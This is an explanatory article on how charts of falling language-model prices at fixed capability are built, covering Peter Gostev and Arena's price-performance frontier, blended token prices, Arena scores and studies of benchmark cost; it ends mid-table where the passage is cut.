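# Peter Gostev's charts of falling language model prices

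## Who Peter Gostev is and how a fixed-capability price chart is made

Peter Gostev is AI Capability Lead at Arena, a company that ranks AI models by users' votes. He makes charts of AI progress, including some that show how the price of a fixed level of language model ability changes over time. According to AI Engineer's *Peter Gostev*, a conference biography, he began in strategy and analytics, including at Accenture, then led AI strategy at the bank NatWest and became Head of AI at Moonpig, an online greeting-card company. AI Data Analytics Network's *Peter Gostev* lists him as Moonpig's Head of AI for a panel on "Tuesday 21st May", which puts the panel in 2024. He still held that post when Matharu interviewed him for the podcast *Agentic AI, Sora & GPT-5*, probably in late 2025, judging by the topics. He had moved to Arena by 21 May 2026, when, according to AI Accelerator Institute's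 *Peter Gostev*, he was due to speak under his Arena title about BullshitBench, his test of whether models notice that a question makes no sense.

A fixed-capability price chart shows, for each date, the lowest price at which a customer could use a model at least as good as a chosen one. Gostev did not invent this kind of chart. The research institute Epoch AI has published a detailed method along with its data, and *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), an article for the investment firm a16z, used a simpler version.

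### Tokens and prices

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one. Appenzeller estimates that the average word is one to two tokens. Each model splits text into tokens differently, so the same page can take more tokens on one model than on another, and the price per token is only a rough guide to the price per page.

Most providers set one price for input, the text a customer sends, and another for output, the text the model writes back. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, OpenAI charged $0.03 per thousand input tokens and $0.06 per thousand output tokens, according to Outlook Business' *AI Usage Cost Falls 10x Every 12 Months*. Prices are now conventionally quoted per million tokens, which makes those prices $30 and $60. These are list prices, which the provider publishes for use through its programming interface,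 before any discount.

A chart has room for one price per model, so its maker has to combine the two. The result is a blended price:

blended price = (input weight × input price + output weight × output price) / (sum of the weights)

The weights are a guess about how people use models, and analysts guess differently. Epoch AI weighted input and output prices three to one, as Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and tracks their prices, did at the time. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, used 80% input and 20% output in a letter to readers (Ng (2024), *Falling LLM Token Prices and What They Mean for AI Companies*). Appenzeller took the plain average of the two prices.

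The blended prices on the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 18 November fit a ratio of three parts output to one part input. The column is marked "3:1", which looks like Epoch AI's ratio of three parts input to one part output. For Gemini 3 Flash, the investor Tunguz (2025) gives an output price of $3 and an 80/20 blend of $1.00, which implies an input price of $0.50. At those prices, three parts input would give a blend of about $1.13, and three parts output would give about $2.38. The coding leaderboard that Arena (2026) posted in May lists $2.38.

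The weights used to blend input and output prices can also change. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* now specifies seven parts cache hits, two parts input and one part output. A cache hit is input text that the provider has kept from an earlier request and usually bills at a lower rate. Even with no discount for cached text, GPT-4's input and output prices blend to $33 under the new weights, compared with $37.50 under the old ones. A chart that switches from the old weights to the new ones will therefore show a price drop even if no company cut its prices.

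### Scores and thresholds

A chart of flagship prices may not show progress, because the newest models are often no cheaper than their predecessors. Appenzeller points out that in November 2024 OpenAI's leading model, o1, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at launch. To show progress, the chart-maker has to compare prices at a fixed level of quality, which requires a score that measures quality.

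One kind of score comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Charts that reach back to 2023 or earlier usually use MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Other benchmarks include GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) and HumanEval (short programming problems).

The Arena score works differently. Arena began as Chatbot Arena, which Contrary Research traces to researchers at UC Berkeley. A user types a request, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and votes. Arena then fits the votes with what statisticians call a Bradley-Terry model, as Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes. The fit assigns each model a single number, chosen so that the gap between two models' numbers predicts how often one beats the other. On the Elo scale, borrowed from chess, a model that leads by d points should win with probability

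1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In Epoch AI's data, the original GPT-4 has an Arena score of 1,186, and GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in July 2024, has 1,273. With an 87-point lead, GPT-4o mini should win about 62% of votes between the two. Voters pick the answer they like better, and their votes are not checked against an answer key.

A capability threshold is the score a model must reach to count as having a given capability. It is usually the score of a well-known model, so "GPT-4-class" might mean scoring at least 86 on MMLU or 1,186 on Arena. Epoch AI used every record-setting score on a test as a threshold. Appenzeller picked two MMLU scores, 42 for the GPT-3 level and 83 for the GPT-4 level.

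### Building the chart

After choosing a threshold, the chart-maker collects the score, release date and price of every model that might qualify. Prices come from providers' pages or from Artificial Analysis. Scores come from Artificial Analysis, Arena, Epoch AI's database or the developers' announcements. Old prices are harder to find because providers overwrite their pages. Appenzeller used the Internet Archive to find them. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a paper on the cost of running benchmarks, took its prices from the Internet Archive's copies of Artificial Analysis pages, starting in April 2024.

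Anyone can download and host an open model's weights, so many companies sell access to the same model at different prices. Epoch AI used the developer's price if there was one and the median price across sellers otherwise. When a company changed a model's price after release, Epoch AI added a new entry with the new price and date. It excluded reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, because they use so many more tokens that their price per token would make them look cheaper to use than they are.

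Next comes the selection. The chart-maker sorts the qualifying models by date and goes down the list, keeping a model only if it costs less than every qualifying model before it. What survives is a series of record lows. Epoch AI's data give these for two definitions of GPT-4 level, in dollars per million tokens at three parts input to one part output:

| Date | MMLU of 86 or more | Arena score of 1,186 or more |
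|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4, $37.50 | GPT-4, $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo, $15.00 | GPT-4 Turbo, $15.00 |
| March 2024 | | Claude 3 Sonnet, $6.00 |
| April 2024 | | Llama 3 70B, $0.89 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, $7.50, then Gemini 1.5 Pro, $2.19 | Gemini 1.5 Flash, $0.13 |
| October 2024 | | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, $0.07 |
| February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, $0.18 | |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 88 on MMLU in June 2024, better than anything above it in the MMLU column, but at $6.00 it set no record and drops out. (The May 2024 prices for the two Gemini models look like ones that Google introduced later that year, so the true fall was probably less abrupt than the table suggests. Backdating of this kind is easy to do and hard to spot on a finished chart.)

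The same selection can be shown on a plot of price against score for every model on sale at one moment. The models that no rival beats on both price and score form the price-performance frontier, or Pareto frontier, and the cheapest model above a threshold is always on it. A fixed-capability chart shows how the frontier's price at a given score falls over time.

Last, the chart-maker plots the record lows against time, with price on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. A fall from $10 to $1 therefore takes up as much room as one from $1 to $0.10. On an ordinary axis that runs up to $37.50, prices below a dollar would be hard to tell apart. The logarithmic axis also turns a price that falls by the same factor every year into a straight line, whose slope gives the factor. Epoch AI fitted such a line to each series, after checking that it described the prices much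 better than a straight line on an ordinary axis.

### The rate of decline, worked through

For two prices and the time between them, the rate of decline is

rate = (old price / new price)^(1/years)

A rate of 10x means the same capability costs a tenth as much a year later. Some writers give the yearly drop as a percentage instead. Ng compared GPT-4 at $36 with GPT-4o at $4, seventeen months later, and reported a drop of 79% a year, which is equivalent to a rate of 4.7x.

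The comparison that produces the big numbers is between GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini. In OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), the launch announcement of 18 July, the new model cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. GPT-4 had cost $30 and $60 sixteen months earlier. How far the price fell depends on the blend:

| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Total fall | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
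| Input only | $30.00 | $0.15 | 200x | 53x |
| 80% input, 20% output | $36.00 | $0.24 | 150x | 43x |
| Three parts input, one part output | $37.50 | $0.26 | 143x | 41x |
| Plain average | $45.00 | $0.375 | 120x | 36x |
| One part input, three parts output | $52.50 | $0.49 | 108x | 33x |
| Output only | $60.00 | $0.60 | 100x | 32x |

The fall is between 100x and 200x whatever weights are used, because a blended price always falls by a factor between those of the prices it combines. Over sixteen months, this twofold range narrows to a yearly rate of between 32x and 53x.

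Willison (2025) excerpts a February 2025 blog post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the price per token "dropped about 150x" between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This much-quoted figure cannot be for GPT-4o, which launched at $5 and $15, a roughly fivefold fall on any of these weights. It probably comes from the 80/20 weighting, where it matches the price of GPT-4o mini.

The formula is unreliable over short intervals. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both scored 79 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. GPT-4o cost $7.50 in May 2024, and GPT-4o mini cost $0.26 in July. The price therefore fell 29-fold in 66 days, and raising 29 to the power of 1/years gives a fall of more than a hundred million times a year. Epoch AI reported a rate only where it had at least four record lows to fit, which helps avoid the most extreme results.

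### Whether GPT-4o mini counts as GPT-4-class

The arithmetic in the example assumes that GPT-4o mini is as good as GPT-4. On MMLU, OpenAI reported a score of 82.0% for GPT-4o mini, below GPT-4's 86% and one point short of Appenzeller's more lenient threshold of 83%. On Arena, it easily outscored GPT-4. The launch announcement also claimed that users preferred it to "GPT-4", but a footnote identifies that model as a version of GPT-4 Turbo, which was stronger than GPT-4 according to Epoch AI's figures.

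GPT-4o mini belongs on an Arena chart of GPT-4-class prices but not on an MMLU one, and the choice of test matters far more than the choice of weights. In July 2024, the cheapest GPT-4-class model in Epoch AI's table cost $2.19 when the class was defined by MMLU and $0.13 when it was defined by Arena score, a seventeenfold difference. Epoch AI's fitted prices fell about 16x a year in the MMLU series and about 76x a year in the Arena series, though both series start with the same model at the same price.

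Other tests give odder results. On HumanEval, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 71 and GPT-4 scored 67, so by that measure GPT-4-class ability was available for $3.25 three months after GPT-4 appeared, though hardly anyone would have called the two models equal. Claude 3 Haiku only just qualifies on GPQA Diamond, where it and GPT-4 both scored 33. When Epoch AI compared 33 of its own GPQA Diamond results with Artificial Analysis' results for the same models, they differed by 2.9 points on average, so whether a model this close to the threshold qualifies is partly luck.

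Arena scores also change as new votes arrive and Arena revises its methods. On the November 2026 leaderboard, GPT-4o mini still ranks above the original GPT-4, at 272nd against 302nd. But Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, which were all above GPT-4 in Epoch AI's data, now rank below it, between 305th and 325th. The differences in score may be slight, but a strict cut-off ignores that, and redrawing the Arena column with current scores would remove four of its six models. GPT-4o mini would then share the record low for July 2024 with Google's Gemma 2 27B, at $0.26, twice the price that the older scores gave.

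## What the list-price charts claim and who reused them

None of the writers who reused the best-known price charts credits any of them to Gostev. However, in SmartSuite's *Inside how the AI arms race is fueling a golden era* (2025), an interview from his time at Moonpig, he described "an arms race with prices dropping and new products coming out every week". He picked GPT-4.1 mini, the smaller version of a model OpenAI had just released, as the one developers would rely on day to day. He also thought companies competed harder for developers than for consumers, because developers can easily switch models.

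The nearest thing to a Gostev price chart comes from his employer.

### Arena's price post of May 2026

On 21 May 2026 Arena's account on X listed five changes in the price-performance frontier of Text Arena, its ranking for everyday chat. The text survives in traeai's *5 patterns in Text Arena's price–performance Pareto frontier since 2023*, a copy with a machine-written summary. The post names no author, so its figures are Arena's, even though Gostev worked there at the time. Prices are blended, in dollars per million tokens:

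| | 2023 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of GPT-4-level quality | about $50 | about $0.10 |
| Leading Arena score | about 1,330 | about 1,500 |
| Price of the higher-end frontier models | about $50 | about $20 |
| Best score for under $0.20 | about 1,000 | about 1,440 |
| Gap between that score and the leader's | about 350 | about 60 |

The last point was that the companies on the frontier keep changing. One company set the benchmark in 2023–24, others made the later gains, and several Chinese labs were pushing the frontier in the middle of the price range.

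A lead in score predicts a share of votes. The best model of 2023 led the best model under $0.20 by 350 points, so it should have won about 88% of votes between the two. By 2026 the lead was 60 points, which predicts about 59%. A model that cost under $0.20 in May 2026 should beat the best model of 2023 in about 65% of votes.

The figure most likely to be repeated is the 500-fold fall in the price of GPT-4-level quality. GPT-4 came out about 38 months before the post, so that price fell about 7x a year. At the expensive end, prices fell from $50 to $20, or only about 1.3x a year, although buyers were getting a better model each time.

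Arena did not state in the post how it weighted input and output prices. The weights that fit its leaderboard, three parts output to one part input, give GPT-4 a blended price of $52.50, close to the post's $50.

The choice of weighting probably makes Arena's claim a little more modest. GPT-4's output price was twice its input price, whereas Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon both cost five times as much for output as for input, according to Willison (2026), in *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*. If the $0.10 model has the same five-to-one ratio, weighting input more heavily would raise the total fall from 500x to about 700x, and the yearly rate from 7x to just under 8x.

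Most of the fall came early. On Arena's weights, GPT-4o mini cost $0.49 in July 2024 and outscored GPT-4, so the price of GPT-4-level quality had already fallen more than a hundredfold in sixteen months. The price took another twenty-two months to fall from $0.49 to $0.10, a rate of about 2.4x a year. That rate may be too high, since a cheaper model may have already reached GPT-4's level in July 2024. The early drop largely explains why Epoch AI, whose last record low on the Arena measure dates from October 2024, found a rate of 76x a year from the same starting model.

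A likely reason for the slowdown is that nobody gains much by selling GPT-4-level text for less than ten cents. Developers seem to have used their later savings to offer better models at low prices, which a chart with a fixed threshold cannot show. In November 2026, according to Willison, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all charged $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output on their small models, at least for shorter prompts. Arena's weights give a blended price of $0.40, four times the price in the May post.

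The price at the expensive end has also fallen since May. The $20 in the post matches Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which still scored just over 1,500 on Arena's leaderboard of 22 November. By then the cheapest model above 1,500 was Gemini 4 Neon, at $6, while Claude Fable 5 scored 1,504 and cost $40. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 1,498 and cost $3, so lowering the threshold by two points would halve the price, though that difference in score predicts only a 50.3% to 49.7% split of the votes.

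On the day of the post, Arena also pointed readers to a page where they could sort the frontier by developer, licence and price, according to traeai's *Dive into the details of the Text Arena Pareto frontier* (2026). Arena now plots that frontier using the median cost of a task instead of the price per token. It leaves out 315 of its 427 models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, because it lacks cost data for them, so readers can't use the current chart to retrace the fall from $50.

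### Whether Arena scores from different years are comparable

Arena's 500x price drop holds only if the scores of GPT-4 and a ten-cent model from 2026 measure the same thing. They may not, because the two models faced different opponents, and different people judged them on different requests.

The change of opponents is the lesser problem. Arena fits the votes together instead of comparing a rating that GPT-4 earned in 2023 with one that a new model earned in 2026. Its November leaderboard uses 9.2 million votes to place models from LLaMA 13B to Gemini 4 Carbon on one scale. The fit links models that were never compared directly through opponents they shared. If A beats B in 64% of votes, which is a lead of 100 points, and B beats C equally often, the fit puts A 200 points above C and predicts that A would win 76% of votes between them, even if no user ever compared the two.

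Only the differences between scores matter in this calculation, so Arena could add 100 points to every model's score without changing any prediction. This makes it unsafe to mix scores copied from the site at different times. GPT-4 has 1,186 points in Epoch AI's data, while the best score of 2023 is about 1,330 in Arena's post. The release of the stronger GPT-4 Turbo that November may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. A chart that combined GPT-4's score from an old download with other models' scores from the current page would wrongly include models that are worse than GPT-4.

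The change in users and requests is harder to deal with. The Bradley-Terry model does not include who is voting or what they ask. If requests get harder, each link in the chain reflects the requests of its own period, and the fit can't show how GPT-4 would have handled the later ones.

In his talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?* at the AI Engineer Europe conference in April 2026, Gostev (2026) showed each company's best Arena score over time, drawn from roughly 700 text models going back to GPT-4 in the second quarter of 2023. The scores rise, and the chart does not include price. He then warned that users' prompts and expectations have changed since the early days, so people can become less satisfied even while models improve.

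The 500x estimate could be too low or too high. If GPT-4 does worse on today's requests than its score predicts, the score overstates the performance a cheaper model has to match, and the price of matching GPT-4 has fallen by more than 500x. If small models got their scores from easy chat and would lose to GPT-4 on harder work, the price has fallen by less. GPT-4o mini's results hint at the second possibility, since it beat GPT-4 in users' votes but not on MMLU. A direct vote between GPT-4 and a ten-cent model on current requests would be better evidence than either result.

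In his talk, Gostev calculated how often Arena users marked both answers as bad in contests between the top 25 models, a measure that depends less on the opponent. The share was roughly 17–20% before reasoning models arrived, about 12% after OpenAI released o1, and about 9% in the latest period. If users have also become more demanding, these figures understate the improvement.

Dissatisfaction fell unevenly across subjects. For mathematics, the rate dropped considerably from around 25–27%, while creative writing improved less. Gostev also separated out about 40,000 prompts that called for expertise. Among those about software, dissatisfaction fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026, but medicine, finance and law improved less. He suggested that developers may have concentrated less on those fields in training.

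These results support the rise in Arena's top scores. They give much less support to the claim about ten-cent models, because Gostev deliberately left out contests between weak models. His other test, BullshitBench, gives some reason for caution about cheap models, which can match GPT-4 in users' votes and still be worse at noticing a bad question. Each model was given about 155 nonsensical questions, and the lowest-ranked were often older and smaller models that would answer almost anything. Size may not be the cause, since Gostev found no clear pattern when he plotted a small set of open models by number of parameters.

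### Other charts and the rates they imply

Several people had made similar comparisons before Arena did. According to Willison in *The cost of AI reasoning over time*, Karina Nguyen of Anthropic plotted models' cost per token against their MMLU scores in April 2024. Anthropic's own Claude 3 Haiku had the lowest cost for its score. A chart like this shows which models are good value but does not give a single rate of price decline.

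Ethan Mollick, a business professor with a widely read newsletter, shared two charts that circulated in early 2025. *Why the Cost of AI Keeps Magically Going Down?* (Romero, 2025) reprinted both. One tracked the price and Arena scores of GPT-4-type models over time, and the other plotted cost against GPQA Diamond scores. DigitalRosh's *The AI Cost Drop* traces the GPQA chart to Mollick's newsletter of 24 February 2025 and notes that the costs for one Gemini model were estimates. Neither article identifies who made the charts, so there is no basis for crediting them to Gostev.

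Romero took the charts to show an "inverse relationship between cost and performance". That is true only over time. On any one day, a customer who already has the best model available at a given price must pay more for a better one.

Appenzeller's figure of a 10x price fall per year spread furthest. He reported in an article for a16z that GPT-3 was the only model that could score 42 on MMLU in November 2021, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, Llama 3.2 3B reached that score for $0.06 per million tokens, a thousandfold fall, or exactly 10x a year. For a score of 83, the price fell 62x between March 2023 and November 2024, or about 12x a year. He searched only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so the fall would be larger if another company had a cheaper model that reached the same score.

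Andrew Ng's 2024 letter, *Falling LLM Token Prices and What They Mean for AI Companies*, tracks the price of OpenAI's main model instead of using a threshold. OpenAI followed GPT-4 with GPT-4 Turbo at $14, then GPT-4o, which launched at $7 and later dropped to $4. Ng's rate of decline, 4.7x a year, understates how fast the price of GPT-4-level performance was falling, because each model was better than the last. The rate rises to 7.7x with the $2 price for customers who could wait up to 24 hours for an answer.

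Even after the price cut, GPT-4o was only 9x cheaper than GPT-4 on Ng's weights, far less than the 150x that Sam Altman claimed for the pair. Altman's claim is also hard to reconcile with the general rate of about 10x every 12 months that he gave in the same paragraph, quoted by Willison (2025). A 150x fall between early 2023 and mid-2024 would be about 43x a year. His comparison of AI with Moore's law is better supported. He gave Moore's law as 2x every 18 months, or 1.6x a year, and even GPT-4o's price fell much faster than that.

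The investor Elad Gil claimed a 240x fall in 18 months, starting from $180 per million tokens. The standard GPT-4 never cost that much, but Willison, in *Items tagged gpt4*, lists a version for longer prompts at $60 for input and $120 for output, which add up to $180. GPT-4o mini's prices, $0.15 and $0.60, add up to $0.75, and $180 divided by $0.75 is 240. If Gil got his number this way, he added the prices instead of averaging them, which does not affect the ratio, and started with the more expensive version, which doubles the ratio from the 120x that the standard GPT-4 would have given.

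Anand, a blogger, found the same 500x price drop as Arena, but over less than half the time. He compared "college-junior level" ability at $10 in November 2023 with Gemma 2 at $0.02 in April 2025. The $10 matches GPT-4 Turbo's input price, so he seems to have ignored the output price, which was three times as high.

| Claim | What it compares | Total fall | Period | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
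| Ng | GPT-4 to GPT-4o after its price cut | 9x | 17 months | 4.7x |
| Arena | Price of GPT-4's Arena score | 500x | 38 months | 7x |
| a16z | Price of an MMLU score of 42 | 1,000x | 36 months | 10x |
| a16z | Price of an MMLU score of 83 | 62x | 20 months | 12x |
| Gil | GPT-4 level, starting at $180 | 240x | 18 months | 39x |
| Altman | "GPT-4 to GPT-4o" | 150x | 16 months | 43x |
| Anand | "College-junior level" | 500x | 17 months | 80x |

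The three highest rates come from periods of a year and a half or less that include the price collapse of 2024. The two comparisons that cover three years or more give 7x and 10x a year. The longer periods are a better basis for forecasting prices, though Arena's figures suggest that even 7x a year is now too fast for GPT-4-level models.

The 10x figure has been reused anyway. *The Price of Progress* credits popular blog posts, citing Appenzeller's as an example, with starting the discussion of falling prices. In the summer of 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* still used his rate as background to a round of price cuts. It reported that the pace had changed that summer, when OpenAI cut the input price of GPT-5.6 Luna from $1 to $0.20. Measuring a cut like this requires no threshold or benchmark, because the model is the same. But OpenAI cut the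 price of GPT-5.6 Terra, its mid-tier model, by only 20%, so customers' savings that summer depended heavily on which model they were already using.

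## What studies of benchmark cost find

The list-price charts track the price of a token. What a customer pays for a piece of work also depends on how many tokens the model uses to do it:

cost per task = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / 1,000,000

where both prices are per million tokens.

Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens to answer a question, so the answer costs one cent. A new model costs $1 per million tokens but writes out long reasoning first and uses 8,000 tokens, so its answer costs 0.8 cents. A chart of list prices would show a tenfold fall, but the customer would save 20%, or nothing if the new model needed 10,000 tokens.

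Reasoning models have made such cases common, because customers pay for the reasoning as well as the answer. According to *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning accounted for 94.7% of the spending on generated text in the median run with reasoning switched on. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, the share rose from 76.7% at the "high" effort setting to 85.5% at "xhigh". Higher effort often improved accuracy only slightly.

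Two models with the same token price can also cost very different amounts to use. *Razavi-Bench* (Zhang, Toomey and Jang, 2026) tested 73 models on 50 questions about analog circuits. Gemini 4 Carbon wrote about 3.5 times as many tokens per answer as Gemini 4 Argon, but Google charges the same per token for both, so they would appear at the same height on a chart of list prices.

Comparing what it costs to run each model on the same benchmark questions accounts for both the price of tokens and the number used, which comparing token prices alone does not.

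### How fast the cost of a fixed score falls

Epoch AI's March 2025 study used token prices and left out reasoning models. Across six benchmarks, the price of reaching a fixed score fell by 9x to 900x a year, with a median of 50x. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, fell by 40x a year.

The 40x figure is the slope of a fitted line. The record low price fell from $37.50 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to $0.12 for Phi 4 in December 2024, or 27x a year. The line is steeper because it starts above GPT-4's actual price, at about $53, and ends below Phi 4's, at $0.08.

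The fastest and slowest price declines both come from short series. Epoch AI's fitted price for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond fell by about 900x a year, based on four models released over seven months. The slowest decline, for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval, is based on eighteen months of data. When Epoch AI excluded data from before January 2024, the median decline rose from 50x to 200x a year, but Epoch AI was unsure whether the recent pace would last.

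Epoch AI also checked whether token prices were a fair proxy for the cost of running a test. It used token counts from its own test runs to estimate six trends in evaluation cost, which were similar to the trends in token prices. The widest gap was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level on GPQA Diamond, where evaluation cost fell 200x a year and token price fell 400x. On a logarithmic axis, those two slopes are only about 12% apart. The check supports using token prices for models sold up to early 2025, but it doesn't cover the reasoning models that followed.

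Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, a price index for AI services, sets Epoch AI's range beside a much lower one: five to ten times a year, from Gundlach and colleagues' November 2025 paper on the cost of running benchmarks. They combined past token prices with records of the tokens each model used, and they included reasoning models. They then estimated how the cost of a given score changed over time, using only models that had improved on earlier ones in price or accuracy:

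| Benchmark | Fall in cost per year | 90% interval | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x | 53 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32x | 13 |

The software interval is too wide to rule out that costs did not fall at all.

The same team tried to work out how much of the fall came from better algorithms. They first narrowed the data to open models, because any company can host these and competition should keep prices close to costs. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of a given score from open models fell 4.6x a year. Hardware for the same amount of computing gets about 30% cheaper each year, a factor of 1.4. Dividing 4.6 by 1.4 leaves about 3x a year for better algorithms, but this remainder also includes anything the team did not account for, such as a change in hosting companies'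 margins.

These rates are lower than Epoch AI's partly because they average over weak and strong models. Costs fell almost 32x a year at the highest levels of performance, close to Epoch AI's 40x, but only about 1.7x at the lowest. Counting tokens probably lowers the rates too, because the data now include long reasoning. The data also run to late 2025, so the price collapse of 2024 has less weight.

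A summer 2025 analysis of coding tasks found that costs fell much faster. It used WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning problems in which a model writes code and revises it over five attempts. For each month, the analyst recorded the cost per task of the cheapest model at each accuracy level from 5% to 55%. Costs halved about every two months, which is 64x a year. Two other ways of fitting the line gave halving times of 2.4 and 1.7 months, equivalent to 33x and 146x a year.

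In the same data, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about 60 cents a task, and Llama 3.3 70B reached its score for 0.14 cents, a 430-fold fall. Measured up to Llama 3.3's release in December 2024, that is about 60x a year. Llama 3.3 was still the analyst's example of a cheap match in August 2025, and measured up to then the rate is only about 16x. (The analyst also ran old models at 2025 prices. Any open model that had become cheaper since its release would therefore look cheap too early.)

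The longest cost study is Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), a report for Epoch AI that covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. For each date, Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score. According to Zhu, the search covered different reasoning settings and token budgets as well as different models. The settings matter because the same model can be cheap at low effort and expensive at high effort, so a customer who needs only a modest score can choose low effort.

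Roodman found that costs had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. That leaves about 8% of the original cost after a year, a 13x fall. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, break this down by subject, with costs falling 7x to 10x a year on games and 16x to 19x on mathematics. Coarser evidence suggests that the overall pace goes back to GPT-3's full release in November 2021.

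Their main example is far from typical. They estimate that OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question in January 2025, and that GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 just under eighteen months later. That 725-fold fall is about 80x a year, six times the average rate. (The release date they give, 31 January, is that of o3-mini, the smaller version. The full o3 came out in April.)

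How long ago a model first reached a score explains much of the difference. The cost of matching a score falls at a rate of 75x a year when a model first reaches it, and 4.7x a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

They also compare AI with earlier technologies. By their estimate its price has fallen four times faster than that of DNA sequencing, six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries, and 54 times faster than electricity in the century up to 1973. These multiples must refer to slopes on a logarithmic axis, because dividing 13x by 18 would mean that batteries were getting more expensive. They are easier to picture as halving times:

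| Technology | Approximate time for the price to halve |
|---|---|
| AI at a fixed benchmark score | 3 months |
| DNA sequencing | 13 months |
| Computing | 20 months |
| Lithium batteries | 5 years |
| Electricity, up to 1973 | 15 years |

The comparison somewhat overstates how fast AI prices fall, because the average includes new scores, whose prices were falling fastest. But even at 4.7x a year, the price halves in about five and a half months, so AI would still rank first. A harder problem is that two models with the same score may not be equally useful, whereas a kilowatt-hour does the same work whoever sells it. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy and warn against reading their numbers as exact.

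### The rising cost of the best models

Gundlach and colleagues found, however, that the cost of running the record-holding model rose between 3x and 18x a year on the three benchmarks. They attributed this to bigger models and longer reasoning. For example, if the price of computing falls tenfold but one more point of accuracy takes a hundred times as much computing, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

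They also asked how much of the progress in scores came from spending more. On GPQA Diamond, record scores rose 48% faster than the cost-adjusted scores of models on the price-performance frontier, meaning those that no rival beat on both cost and accuracy. On SWE-bench Verified and AIME, they rose only 12% and 14% faster. A good part of the gains on science questions seems to have come from extra computing, while cheap models improved at coding and mathematics almost as fast as expensive ones. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers to practice problems, helped most in those two subjects. This training does not directly make a model more expensive to run.

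Models can differ greatly in cost on long tasks. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents, the estimated cost of a full run ranged from about $285 for Hunyuan Hy4 to about $30,581 for GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest pass rate. Astra solved about 2.4 times as many tasks for 107 times the money. The cost per solved task was $19 for Hy4 and $838 for Astra, but Hy4's lower price doesn't help with the tasks that only Astra could solve.

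The last few percentage points are expensive on short questions too. On the circuit questions, Zhang and colleagues could get a score of about 88% for under $3, which covered three answers to each of the 50 questions. A score of about 95% cost $8, and reaching the top score, 3.5 points higher, cost another $20.

### Why the rates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from each study's starting point. The first model to reach a score is often an expensive flagship, so the starting price is high. Claude Fable 5 was the first to score 90% on the circuit questions, in June 2026, at a cost of $79.33. By November, Hy4 could reach that score for $4.77, a 17-fold fall in five months. If the price kept falling at that rate for a year, the total fall would be about 900-fold, the same as Epoch AI's highest rate.

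Even on one benchmark, the measured price drop depends on the score chosen. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the price of reaching 70% on the circuit questions fell by a factor of 2.6, while the price of reaching 60% fell by a factor of 11. Both comparisons start from the same model at the same price.

Roodman found that cost per task fell 13x a year, slightly faster than the 10x and 12x that Appenzeller found for token prices, even though answers have become much longer. The likely reason is that the cheapest way to reach an old score seldom involves long reasoning. Longer answers have more effect on the results when a study looks at typical models instead of the cheapest. Zhang and colleagues found that a fully correct answer to any one circuit question had become more expensive, because answers grew longer faster than tokens became cheaper. The median cost across all fully correct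 answers still fell, from 5.2 cents to 3.9 cents, because cheaper models had started getting the questions right.

Zhu took the average approach furthest, with what economists call a hedonic index. Zhu related the list prices of hundreds of models to a measure of their capability, rather than following the cheapest model above a threshold, then estimated how the price of constant capability changed each month. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year, or only 1.7x (95% interval 1.1x to 2.4x). The result also depends on how Zhu treats errors in the capability scores. Almost all of the fall came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices, rather than from companies cutting the prices of existing models.

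Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a blog post by the consultancy CatalystNeuro, reported that the cost of one level of capability fell 56-fold over nearly the same months, from $1.22 to $0.022 per task. The two results are compatible because a single very cheap model sets a record low on the day it appears but barely moves an average over hundreds of listings. How much a customer saves therefore depends on their willingness to switch models.

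Zhu also tried to measure cost per completed task and could not establish any decline. This is weak evidence against Roodman's 13x figure, because Zhu's token counts all come from one round of measurements in summer 2026. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in the data released with Roodman's report.

| Source | What gets cheaper | Period | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
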